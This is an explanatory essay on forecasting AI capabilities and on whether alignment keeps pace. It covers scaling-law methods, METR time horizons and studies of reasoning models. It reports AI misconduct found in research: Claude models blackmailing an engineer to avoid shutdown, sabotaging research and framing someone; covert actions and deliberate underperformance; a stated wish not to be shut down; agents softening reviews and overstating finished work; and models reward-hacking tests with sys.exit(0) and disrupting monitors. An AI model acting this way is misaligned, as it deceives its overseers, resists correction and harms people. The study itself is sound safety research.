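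A single success gives only a rough estimate, because nine times out of ten it comes between attempts 500 and 30,000. Averaging over many questions makes the estimate steadier.

To turn these rates into a forecast, Hu and colleagues assumed that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, at the same speed for every token. The success rate $P$ is then

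$$P(N) = \exp\left(-cN^{-\alpha}\right), \qquad \ln(-\ln P) = \ln c - \alpha \ln N$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. The second form is a straight line when plotted against $\ln N$, so a few small models are enough to extend it. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in size halves $-\ln P$:

| Parameters | Success rate | Expected score on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.01% | 0 |
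| 1 billion | 1% | 1 |
| 10 billion | 10% | 10 |
| 100 billion | 32% | 32 |

On an ordinary test, the two smaller models would look almost equally incapable. By sampling many answers from each, a tester could measure their success rates and use them to predict those of the other two models.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained themselves. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that one with 2.4 billion would solve 5.987 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval. It solved 5.990 percent, which made this their most accurate prediction. On a task of guessing films from emojis, they predicted 0.31 percent and the actual figure was 0.26 percent. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale. Because training data grew in proportion to model size, the largest model took only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest.

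The method doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds far more often than a weak skill does. It also failed on eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rates curved upward from the straight line, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

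Tasks with many steps should produce the opposite error. If each step improves according to the formula, but at its own speed, the easy steps soon stop causing failures and the slowest-improving step limits progress. A straight line drawn from small models would therefore overestimate how well larger ones perform. Hu and colleagues concluded that the number of steps could not explain the acceleration they saw. They suggest that a model may contain several internal circuits for the same task, and that one that is useless in small models could improve quickly and take over in larger ones. This explanation fitted their curves better, but they call their test of it superficial. If it is right, the early trend for a dangerous ability could reflect a different circuit from the one that eventually matters.

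### Moving the threshold with fine-tuning

Another approach is to teach the skill to models that are still too weak to show it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task moves the threshold towards weaker models, and that more training examples move it further. They describe the score with two straight segments, one flat and one rising:

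$$\text{score} = A \max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

$L$ is the pretraining loss, and $B$ is the score of a model without the skill. $E$, the loss at which the score starts to rise, depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data.

The researchers took copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned them on different amounts of data. After fitting the constants, they reduced $D$, the amount of data, to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting $E$ is the predicted loss at which a model will show the skill without fine-tuning. They checked this prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

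On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. Even a margin this small can correspond to a large difference in model size. For Meta's LLaMA 2 family, Snell and colleagues estimate that a difference of 0.15 in loss separates a model with 70 billion parameters from one with about 325 billion.

To find out how early the method would have worked, they removed the most advanced copies one by one. On MMLU and GSM8K, it still succeeded with models that had used about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and CoLA, a test of whether models can recognize grammatical sentences, it needed about half. The GSM8K result was not entirely stable, because one forecast between two successful ones narrowly failed.

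Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. The largest LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16 percent of the difficult programming problems in APPS on its first attempt. They predicted that models trained on the same data would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

The method requires training examples of the skill, so it can't predict a skill that nobody has thought of. To predict a dangerous skill, developers would have to teach it to a model. Berti and colleagues describe an alternative by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who looked for simpler tasks on which small models' scores correlate with the later ability. Zhang and colleagues found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not completely unpredictable.

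### From loss to task scores

Developers can also predict a large model's loss from smaller models, then use the relationship between loss and task scores in those smaller models to predict the large model's score. OpenAI made the furthest-reaching forecast by instead relating task performance directly to training compute. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 describes predicting performance on some tasks from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, which already had those abilities to some degree. OpenAI did not publish the full method and acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

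| Method | What researchers predicted | Reach in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy sampling | Success rate at writing short programs | About 2.6 times |
| Fine-tuning small models | Threshold on MMLU | 4.3 times |
| Fine-tuning small models | Threshold on GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| Fine-tuning small models | Thresholds on CoLA and CommonsenseQA | 2.3 and 1.9 times |
| From compute to score | Abilities that small models already showed | 1,000 times |

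The largest version of GPT-3 used more than 13 times as much compute as the second largest. The fine-tuning method can predict abilities only up to four times ahead in compute, so a developer who applied it to the second-largest version might still have been surprised by what the largest could do.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from the loss even when a model is improving steadily. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to how much probability the model gives each of the wrong options. A model that gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4 will answer correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them has 0.5.

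A model can become more likely to produce the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and still choose the wrong one. A language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, so each option may get very little. Suppose a question has two options, and as the model grows, the probability of the correct one rises from 0.1 to 1 percent while that of the wrong one rises from 0.05 to 2 percent. The model is now ten times as likely to produce the correct answer, which lowers its loss, but its choice has switched from right to wrong.

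Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models. On a hard set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer closely followed training compute for about 90 percent of the questions. When they counted only the probability shared among the listed options, this fell to 40 percent. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the link further, and the Brier score did not restore it. The errors also do not cancel out over many questions, because probability moving from one wrong option to another can change the score without an opposite change elsewhere.

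A better forecast would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these probabilities tend to rise along with that of the correct answer, which gives forecasters some basis for prediction, but the probabilities vary by many orders of magnitude.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18, or 39 percent. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much, showed no trend or jumped.

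Small changes in the set-up could also change the result. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other details. When researchers compared two collections of training text, which one seemed better for a question-answering task depended on whether they measured loss on web pages or on code.

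The 39 percent figure may understate how many tasks follow a regular trend. One reading test showed no trend in a study of models with similar losses, but showed one in a study with a wider range of losses. Some of the other irregular tasks might also look regular with more varied models. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, and they describe the unreliability as a feature of current practice that better methods might overcome.

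In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that the scaling law for loss holds even for models with 4 million parameters, which train in less than an hour on one chip. Earlier studies had missed this because small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The team could not find a reliable law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but with 256, a law fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss of one with 268 million.

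The law's forecasts were less reliable further from the data, because small errors in the fit grew into large errors in the forecast. When the researchers fitted the law to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, mainly because they implied different values for the loss that no amount of training removes.

The same work relies on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities if their pretraining data are the same. This lets a researcher choose the better of two network designs without predicting any particular skill. But developers change their data from one generation to the next, and later training can raise scores at almost the same loss, as it did for OpenAI's o3. Lourie and colleagues conclude that small experiments have limited power to predict large-scale results when the data change.

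### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Forecasters can also extend trends across models that companies have already released. A common measure is METR's time horizon, which describes how difficult a task a model can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that relates those times to a model's chance of success. A 50 percent time horizon of two hours means that the model has an estimated 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model itself usually works much faster.

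On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted that the model would have a time horizon of about 16 hours, up from about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. The forecast used a relationship between overall benchmark scores and time horizons that fitted 14 earlier reasoning models very closely.

In May, METR put the time horizon at 16 hours or more. The Decoder reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The agreement with Donahue's forecast is weak evidence for it, because such an imprecise measurement could hardly have contradicted it. The interval includes both 12 hours, which would mean no progress since Opus 4.6, and 48 hours, which would be a fourfold jump. It also includes 17 hours, the result of two months' growth if the horizon doubles every four months.

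Another analysis, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, used the company's capability index, which also fitted earlier models almost perfectly. It predicted a time horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7, which scores below Mythos Preview on that index. The two analyses therefore led to different forecasts despite their close fits to past models, and METR's measurement is too imprecise to show which is more accurate.

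The cause is a shortage of long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. METR had already enlarged the set in January, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which reduced the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). In December 2026, METR's front page still carried a headline about abilities relevant to AI research "getting harder to measure".

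On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models, according to the system card for Opus 4.7. That trend rose by about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back near the trend. Donahue's method avoided this error only because it started from scores that Mythos Preview had already achieved. The method converts one measurement into another, so it is useful while a slow test is still running but cannot be used to predict a jump before training.

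These numbers don't measure the ability that caused the most concern, finding and exploiting flaws in software. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that three weeks of analysis with the latest models matched a year of manual testing. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out a network attack from start to finish, though the institute expected only poorly protected networks to be at risk at first. Palo Alto Networks initially predicted that attackers would have similar tools within six months, then said it would happen considerably sooner.

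A model's time horizon on one kind of work also poorly predicts its horizon on another. METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks, partly because models had trouble perceiving what was on the screen. A forecast of the average would not have shown either this weakness or the strength in computer security.

### Tests that fail to bring out an ability

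When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the test may not have brought the ability out, which researchers call under-elicitation. A poor prompt, too few attempts or too little room for written reasoning can cause this.

Before METR measures a model's time horizon, its staff use a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that gives the model its tools and to fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate set and check whether it had enough tokens to finish. These checks help most with abilities that are already fairly reliable, because a model that succeeds at a task in 10 percent of attempts still has a 53 percent chance of failing all six.

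Snell's experiments show how much a test can miss when it relies on prompts alone. Models that scored no better than guessing with a few examples in the prompt did better after fine-tuning, often with only a few hundred examples. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning revealed an existing skill or helped the model acquire it. The distinction matters little for a developer who releases a model's parameters, because anyone with a few hundred examples could fine-tune the model in the same way.

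Testers can also miss an ability because they never test for it. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants and asked whether each would reoffend, a use the researchers oppose. The models weren't built for this task, but the largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS, a commercial system designed for it. The model also showed racial bias, wrongly predicting reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones when the prompt stated their race.

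The game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that made the model discuss any subject. Testing the game only on fantasy stories would have revealed little about what players could do with it.

Under-elicitation may explain part of the surprise over Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that smaller models are said to have comparable security abilities. If so, some of those abilities may have existed before anyone tested for them properly, and test results would jump when the testing improved.

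Testing the finished model protects against a failed forecast only if the test brings out the abilities that users could bring out later. A model that scores well without cheating has the ability being tested. A model that scores poorly may still have it, because other methods might bring it out.

### What developers can forecast

Developers can forecast the loss well when they keep the data and methods fixed, tune the small models carefully and do not extrapolate too far. Averages across many benchmarks are the next most predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues (2024), who found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks than when they looked at individual tasks. Even an average can reach a given level earlier or later than its trend predicts, as Anthropic's index did by about five months.

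Nobody can yet reliably forecast when a model will gain a particular skill that current models do not show. The best tested methods can forecast only two to four times ahead in compute, and only for skills that the tester has already identified. New data or a new kind of later training can invalidate the forecast.

Even this short forecasting range is useful if developers test during training as well as before it. A method that can forecast only up to four times the current compute cannot cover a run that uses 13 times the compute of the previous model, but two checks during the run would divide it into three steps of about 2.4 times each. At each check, developers could fine-tune a saved copy on the skill they are worried about and sample many answers from it, then decide on safeguards before continuing. For abilities that nobody has thought to test, they need safeguards that do not depend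 on a forecast, such as releasing the model to a few users first.

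## Whether better reasoning makes a model do what people mean

Tests of ability measure what a model can do when the request is clear. People often leave out conditions they would expect a colleague to infer. Better reasoning could help a model infer them, but it also adds steps in which the model can overlook them.

### One request, three failures

Suppose a scientist tells an AI agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, to free up 200 gigabytes on the lab's server before tonight's experiment. The scientist does not mention that the agent must keep any data that exist nowhere else, and the agent deletes the only copy of last year's measurements. It could have done this for three reasons.

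It may have failed to understand the request. It assumed that nobody needs old files, so it started with the oldest folder.

The model may have understood what the scientist wanted but not been disposed to act on it. In its chain of thought, it noted that the folder had no backup and that the scientist would object, but deleting the folder was the fastest way to reach 200 gigabytes.

The model may instead have failed to carry out its plan. It began by listing the folders that had no backup and planned to leave them alone. Three hundred commands later, after compressing and moving many other files, it deleted one of those folders.

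The damage is the same each time, but a tester can tell the causes apart:

| What the tester does | If understanding fails | If disposition fails | If execution fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model beforehand what the scientist would object to | It leaves out the measurements | It mentions them | It mentions them |
| Adds the condition to the request | Usually solves the problem | May not help | May not help |
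| Repeats the condition before every deletion | Usually solves the problem | May not help | Usually solves the problem |

Better reasoning can improve understanding and still make the result worse. Let $u$ be the chance that a model works out the unstated condition, $d$ the chance that it then decides to respect it, and $s$ the chance that it keeps to that decision at each of $n$ steps. If the steps are independent, the model does what the person meant with probability

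$$P = u \cdot d \cdot s^{n}$$

In an invented case, $d$ is 0.98 and $s$ is 0.999. A quick model works out the condition 80 percent of the time, takes 10 steps, and succeeds 78 percent of the time. A model that reasons at length works out the condition 95 percent of the time but takes 300 steps, and it succeeds only 69 percent of the time.

### What size did and did not provide

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI fine-tuned on responses written by contractors and then trained on people's preferences. Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses 85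 percent of the time.

Size alone therefore did not make models follow people's intentions. GPT-3 probably understood many of the requests, because adding examples of good responses to its prompt reduced how often people preferred the equally large InstructGPT, to 71 percent of the time. But preferences are a rough measure of a model's disposition, since people also respond to a text's tone and accuracy. InstructGPT also did worse on requests with several explicit constraints, a problem that returned with reasoning models.

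A year later, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) found that giving less biased answers when asked to did seem to require a large model. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* tested models with up to 175 billion parameters. One question describes a grandfather and a grandson trying to book a taxi by phone and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text does not contain the answer, so a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype.

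Ganguli and colleagues found that asking models to avoid stereotypes began to work at about 22 billion parameters. The effect generally grew with model size and with more preference training, and it was larger still when the model first wrote out how to avoid bias. They suggest that larger models were better at following instructions and at understanding ideas such as stereotyping and discrimination.

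In the terms used here, size helped with understanding, while the instruction and the preference training supplied the disposition. But understanding the instruction did not guarantee a good result. In a test about law school admissions, some of the largest models overcorrected and favoured Black applicants over otherwise identical white ones. Like other thresholds from the early 2020s, the 22-billion-parameter threshold applies only to one family of models.

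### Training models to reason about rules

Preference training lets a model infer rules from many examples of good and bad responses. In December 2024, OpenAI described a way to teach the rules themselves. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method, which OpenAI used on its o-series of reasoning models:

1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety rules. It writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, then an answer.
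2. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
3. The developers remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, the grading model scores the answers but does not see the chains of thought.

The resulting o1 model was better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers, and it refused fewer harmless requests. Simply making a model more cautious would have improved its resistance but also made it refuse more harmless requests. The training also carried over to requests that were encoded or in other languages when the researchers left these out of the safety data. Reasoning can help in such cases because the model has to decode a request before it can tell which rule applies.

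Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to covert actions, such as lying to a user or secretly doing badly on a test, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained two models to reason about a short set of principles against such actions. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

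These figures probably overstate how much training changed the models' dispositions. The trained models wrote more often that they might be taking a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. A few serious failures also remained after training.

### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

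Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude 4. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to prevent this. They think the main cause was that safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have reverted to what its pretraining text suggested an AI in a dramatic story would do.

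Lack of understanding explained only part of the problem. In one example, a model wrote that using an engineer's affair as leverage could be considered blackmail, then did so anyway because being shut down would stop it from serving its main goal.

The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar scenarios in which it behaves well. This worked poorly unless the training responses also explained why the behaviour was right:

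| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Rate of misconduct in three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

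The last row is the most informative because the user in those conversations faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Claude produced the data by reviewing each draft response against the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave, and then rewriting the draft. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 percent. The benefit therefore came more from the quality of the explanations than from exposure to dilemmas.

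Training directly on scenarios similar to the test lowered the rate of misconduct on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so the test became less useful without the model becoming much safer. The model trained on advice did better on an older version of those audits. In a further experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

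These results support teaching a model reasons, but they are not evidence that longer thinking makes it behave better. The reasoning in the advice and scenario data was the explanation the model gave to the user, not a hidden chain of thought.

OpenAI got a less encouraging result from training on documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations similar to those they described, but that this effect tended to disappear after training for reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agents, whether the model had read documents about aligned or misaligned AI made no substantial difference.

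The two companies used different models, documents and tests, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. Their later training also differed. Anthropic found that the benefit of its documents survived reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that training were meant to make the model harmless, so they pushed in the same direction as the documents. Training for reasoning rewards other things, so Anthropic's result doesn't show that the benefit would survive a long run of training on mathematics and code.

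### Instructions lost during long reasoning

A model with the right disposition still has to carry out the request. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 23 open reasoning models do this. Its 420 prompts were mathematics problems with one, two or three added constraints that a program could check, such as answering in Chinese, using no commas or ending with a particular phrase.

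The best model, Qwen3-14B, obeyed every constraint in only 50.7 percent of its responses. It met 67 percent of the constraints when they were counted separately, so part of the low score comes from requiring all of them at once. Size was again a poor predictor of how well models followed instructions. Qwen3-4B did slightly better than a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters.

In Fu and colleagues' results, models that solved a larger share of math problems without constraints generally also obeyed every constraint on a larger share of prompts, with a correlation of about 0.77. This conflicts with their conclusion that there is a trade-off between reasoning ability and obedience. It doesn't rule out a trade-off within a single model, because models that had better training overall may do better on both.

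Comparisons that start from the same base model are more informative. On two general tests of instruction following, the versions trained for reasoning did worse than the ordinary assistants. Limiting the length of the chain of thought improved instruction following somewhat but made the answers less accurate. The constraints also lowered accuracy, from 71 to 64 percent for Qwen3-14B and from 53 to 32 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

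Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer. If so, repeating the instruction just before the answer should help, as it would for the agent on the lab's server. Alternatively, training on mathematics may have given the models little practice at obeying such constraints, so they lost some of what they had learned before.

The test also measures whether a model follows instructions exactly, which is only part of doing what people mean. Someone who asks for a hard problem to be solved without using commas would probably prefer a correct answer that contains a comma to a wrong answer that doesn't.

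In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow instructions about how to reason. They gave six open models 300 questions with instructions such as reasoning only in French or in fewer than 80 words. On average, the models complied in 15.6 percent of their chains of thought, compared with 57.3 percent of their answers when the same kinds of instruction applied to the answers. No model ever managed to reason in capital letters or in the JSON data format, although one used JSON correctly in 75 percent of its answers.

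Even the 15.6 percent includes some accidental compliance, because the researchers set each word limit so that a model ignoring it would still meet it about one time in five. Models also complied less on question sets they found harder. Fine-tuning on examples of compliant reasoning raised one model's score only from 11 to 27 percent.

Most users care about the answer and may never see the reasoning, so these failures do less harm than one would expect from the figures. They may also result from a deliberate choice. OpenAI, for example, tries not to reward or penalise what its models write in their chains of thought, so that the models are less likely to learn to hide anything there. Models learn to follow instructions in their answers largely through training on those answers, and this evidently does not carry over to their reasoning by itself.

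Both benchmarks tested open models from 2025 or earlier, and most of the models Fu's group tested were small. The results are therefore better evidence that training for reasoning can make models worse at following instructions than evidence of how often current models fail to follow them.

### When more thinking makes the answer worse

Longer reasoning can also damage understanding. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. In one task, the model must say how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, but the prompt includes an irrelevant probability about which varieties they are. With more reasoning, Claude models became more likely to use the probability instead of answering "two". OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distraction better, but were more likely to mistake a simple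 question for a famous puzzle it resembled.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from information about their habits. With longer reasoning, some models relied less on hours of study, which predicted grades well, and more on details that did not. Many everyday requests also contain irrelevant details, and a model that uses all of them in its reasoning may abandon the sensible interpretation.

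The researchers also asked models whether they would accept being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4's answers expressed a stronger wish to continue when it reasoned for longer, although what a model writes about its wishes is weak evidence of what it would do. The researchers looked for tasks that would produce such failures, so their results show that more reasoning is not always safer, but not how common the problem is.

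### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

If a model often fails to do what people mean, it matters whether it fails in the same way each time. A consistent error could come from a wrong goal or a fixed misunderstanding. An error that comes and goes looks more like a failure of execution. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by running models repeatedly on the same tasks and splitting their error into bias, which repeats, and variance, which changes between attempts. With squared error, the split is

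$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Imagine two agents that each delete irreplaceable data in half of their attempts across many tasks. The first deletes data every time on half of the tasks and never on the others. Its error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second deletes data in a random half of its attempts at every task. Its error of 0.5 is 0.25 bias and 0.25 variance, so its incoherence is 0.5.

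Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, on every task and frontier model they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, so they doubt that scale alone will remove this incoherence.

A higher ratio does not mean more failures. An agent that deletes irreplaceable data in a random 10 percent of its attempts at every task has an incoherence of 0.9, but it is much safer than either agent in the example. The finding concerns the kind of error that remains, and on long tasks it makes it less likely that the errors come from steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

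Variable errors are fairly easy to reduce when a question has a short answer, because a user can ask several times and take the most common answer. That doesn't help after an agent has deleted a folder, so deletions need a check beforehand or a backup. These precautions also work against an agent with a bad disposition, provided that it can't get around them.

### Whether alignment improves with capability

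Some evidence suggests that more capable models are also better aligned. In the audit Jared Kaplan published in December 2026, the largest of four recent Claude models misbehaved least. In the September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of capability, because developers improved their alignment training at the same time. Pachocki attributes part of Astra's improvement to long-running alignment work, and Kutasov and colleagues credit new training methods for much of the progress since Claude Opus 4.5. Within a single generation, the larger model can behave worse. Claude Opus 4 was more prone to blackmail and similar misconduct than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which is why the researchers used Sonnet to write the advice data.

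The three-way distinction explains why the claim is partly true. A more capable model will usually understand people better, since understanding a request is itself an ability. Its execution should also become more reliable on tasks of any given length, although people will then give it longer ones. Greater capability does not similarly improve its disposition, which depends on what training rewards and how the model applies those lessons in new situations.

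Pachocki considers this last step the central difficulty, writing that "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment is generalization." Pachocki's essay describes a weakness in each of the two main kinds of training. The first, rewarding good behaviour, works only as far as the training situations cover what the model later encounters. In a security incident involving the company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but broke the spirit of other things they had learned. The second, training on well-chosen documents, may not withstand later training on very hard goals. The model can learn to twist good principles until they permit whatever achieves the goal, and better reasoning could make it better at this.

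Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, similarly wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions.

Some of the results in *Teaching Claude Why* fit this judgement. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its training applied partly to the name. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. But poor generalisation is not inevitable, since a small set of conversations about other people's dilemmas changed how the model itself acted. Lindsey qualified the judgement with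 "often", so it is consistent with both kinds of result.

Misconduct in dramatic scenarios may also be easier to fix than more ordinary misconduct. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that when AI agents ask other agents to review their work, they sometimes word the request in ways that lead to milder reviews. Some of their reports also convince reviewers that they finished work they had not done. This is one researcher's experience, but such behaviour is harder to catch than blackmail because the result looks like success. It could also have a different cause, if training for reasoning rewards work that looks finished.

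The claim that alignment improves with capability therefore holds better for a model's understanding of what people mean than for its disposition to do it. To test the claim properly, developers would have to give base models of different sizes the same alignment training, then compare them in situations unlike those in the training. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence of how their methods work at different scales. Without such evidence, a model's skill at explaining what a person meant is poor evidence that it will do it.

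## What training for reasoning teaches besides reasoning

When the reward depends only on the result, reinforcement learning makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, as in the toy round with the sum of primes. If successful attempts tend to be longer than failed ones, or mention more often how a program will check the answer, training strengthens those habits too, even if no developer chose them.

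### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Suppose a model must write a Python program for a hard competition problem. A checker runs the program and then tests its output. A wrong answer ends the run with an error code, while a run that ends with code 0 passes and earns the reward. The command `sys.exit(0)` immediately ends a Python program with code 0, so a program that calls it before the tests start earns the full reward without solving the problem, which is a simple case of reward hacking.

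Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem. Seven are honest and fail, and one passes by exiting early. Group relative policy optimization gives the early exit an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt −0.38. This makes the model more likely to use the exit command and to write whatever came before it, such as a remark that the checker reads only the exit code. The same command will work on the next problem, while an honest solution would need a different algorithm.

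The shortcut spreads faster when the problems are harder. In a simplified kind of training, the model copies the mix of successful attempts from the previous round. If 1 percent of attempts initially exit early and always succeed, while honest attempts succeed 5 percent of the time, early exits make up 17 percent of attempts after one round, 80 percent after two and 99 percent after three. If honest attempts succeeded 80 percent of the time, early exits would make up only about 2 percent after three rounds. Real updates are smaller, and honest attempts improve with practice, but a shortcut always has its largest advantage on problems the model cannot yet solve.

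Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute saw the same dependence in real training runs. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they got more consistent hacking after they switched to harder problems and kept those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent of the time.

### From cheating on code to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to exit early may learn something much broader than a trick for one kind of checker. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they let models learn hacks in coding environments from the company's production training. The models then misbehaved on tests unrelated to those tasks. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment without Claude's parameters and Anthropic's environments, so Golechha and colleagues rebuilt it with open models and open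 software.

The researchers used two sizes of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 20 and 120 billion. Their coding environment allowed three hacks: the early exit, an object that counts as equal to everything, and a file that changes the results in the test report to "passed". Models rarely discover such hacks unaided, so the researchers introduced them in one of two ways. Some models got a prompt that described the hacks and prohibited their use. Others got no such prompt but had already trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the hacks.

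With the prompt, all four models learned to hack under most settings, despite the instruction. With the documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The researchers then gave the models six tests of wider misbehaviour. The table shows the scores, in percent, for the runs where they list them.

| Model | Source of knowledge | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
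|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, two runs | Prompt | 4.0 and 4.3 | 18 and 18 | 1 and 2 |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4 | 27 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1 | 4 | 18 |
| Olmo 7B, two runs | Documents | 12.8 and 10.0 | 65 and 39 | 4 and 10 |
| Olmo 32B, two runs | Documents | 6.3 and 5.7 | 25 and 15 | 9 and 15 |

Golechha and colleagues conclude that hacking led to some egregious misbehaviour, but not consistently. Much of the average comes from one test, about framing a colleague. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model with the highest average would score 2.4 percent instead of 12.8.

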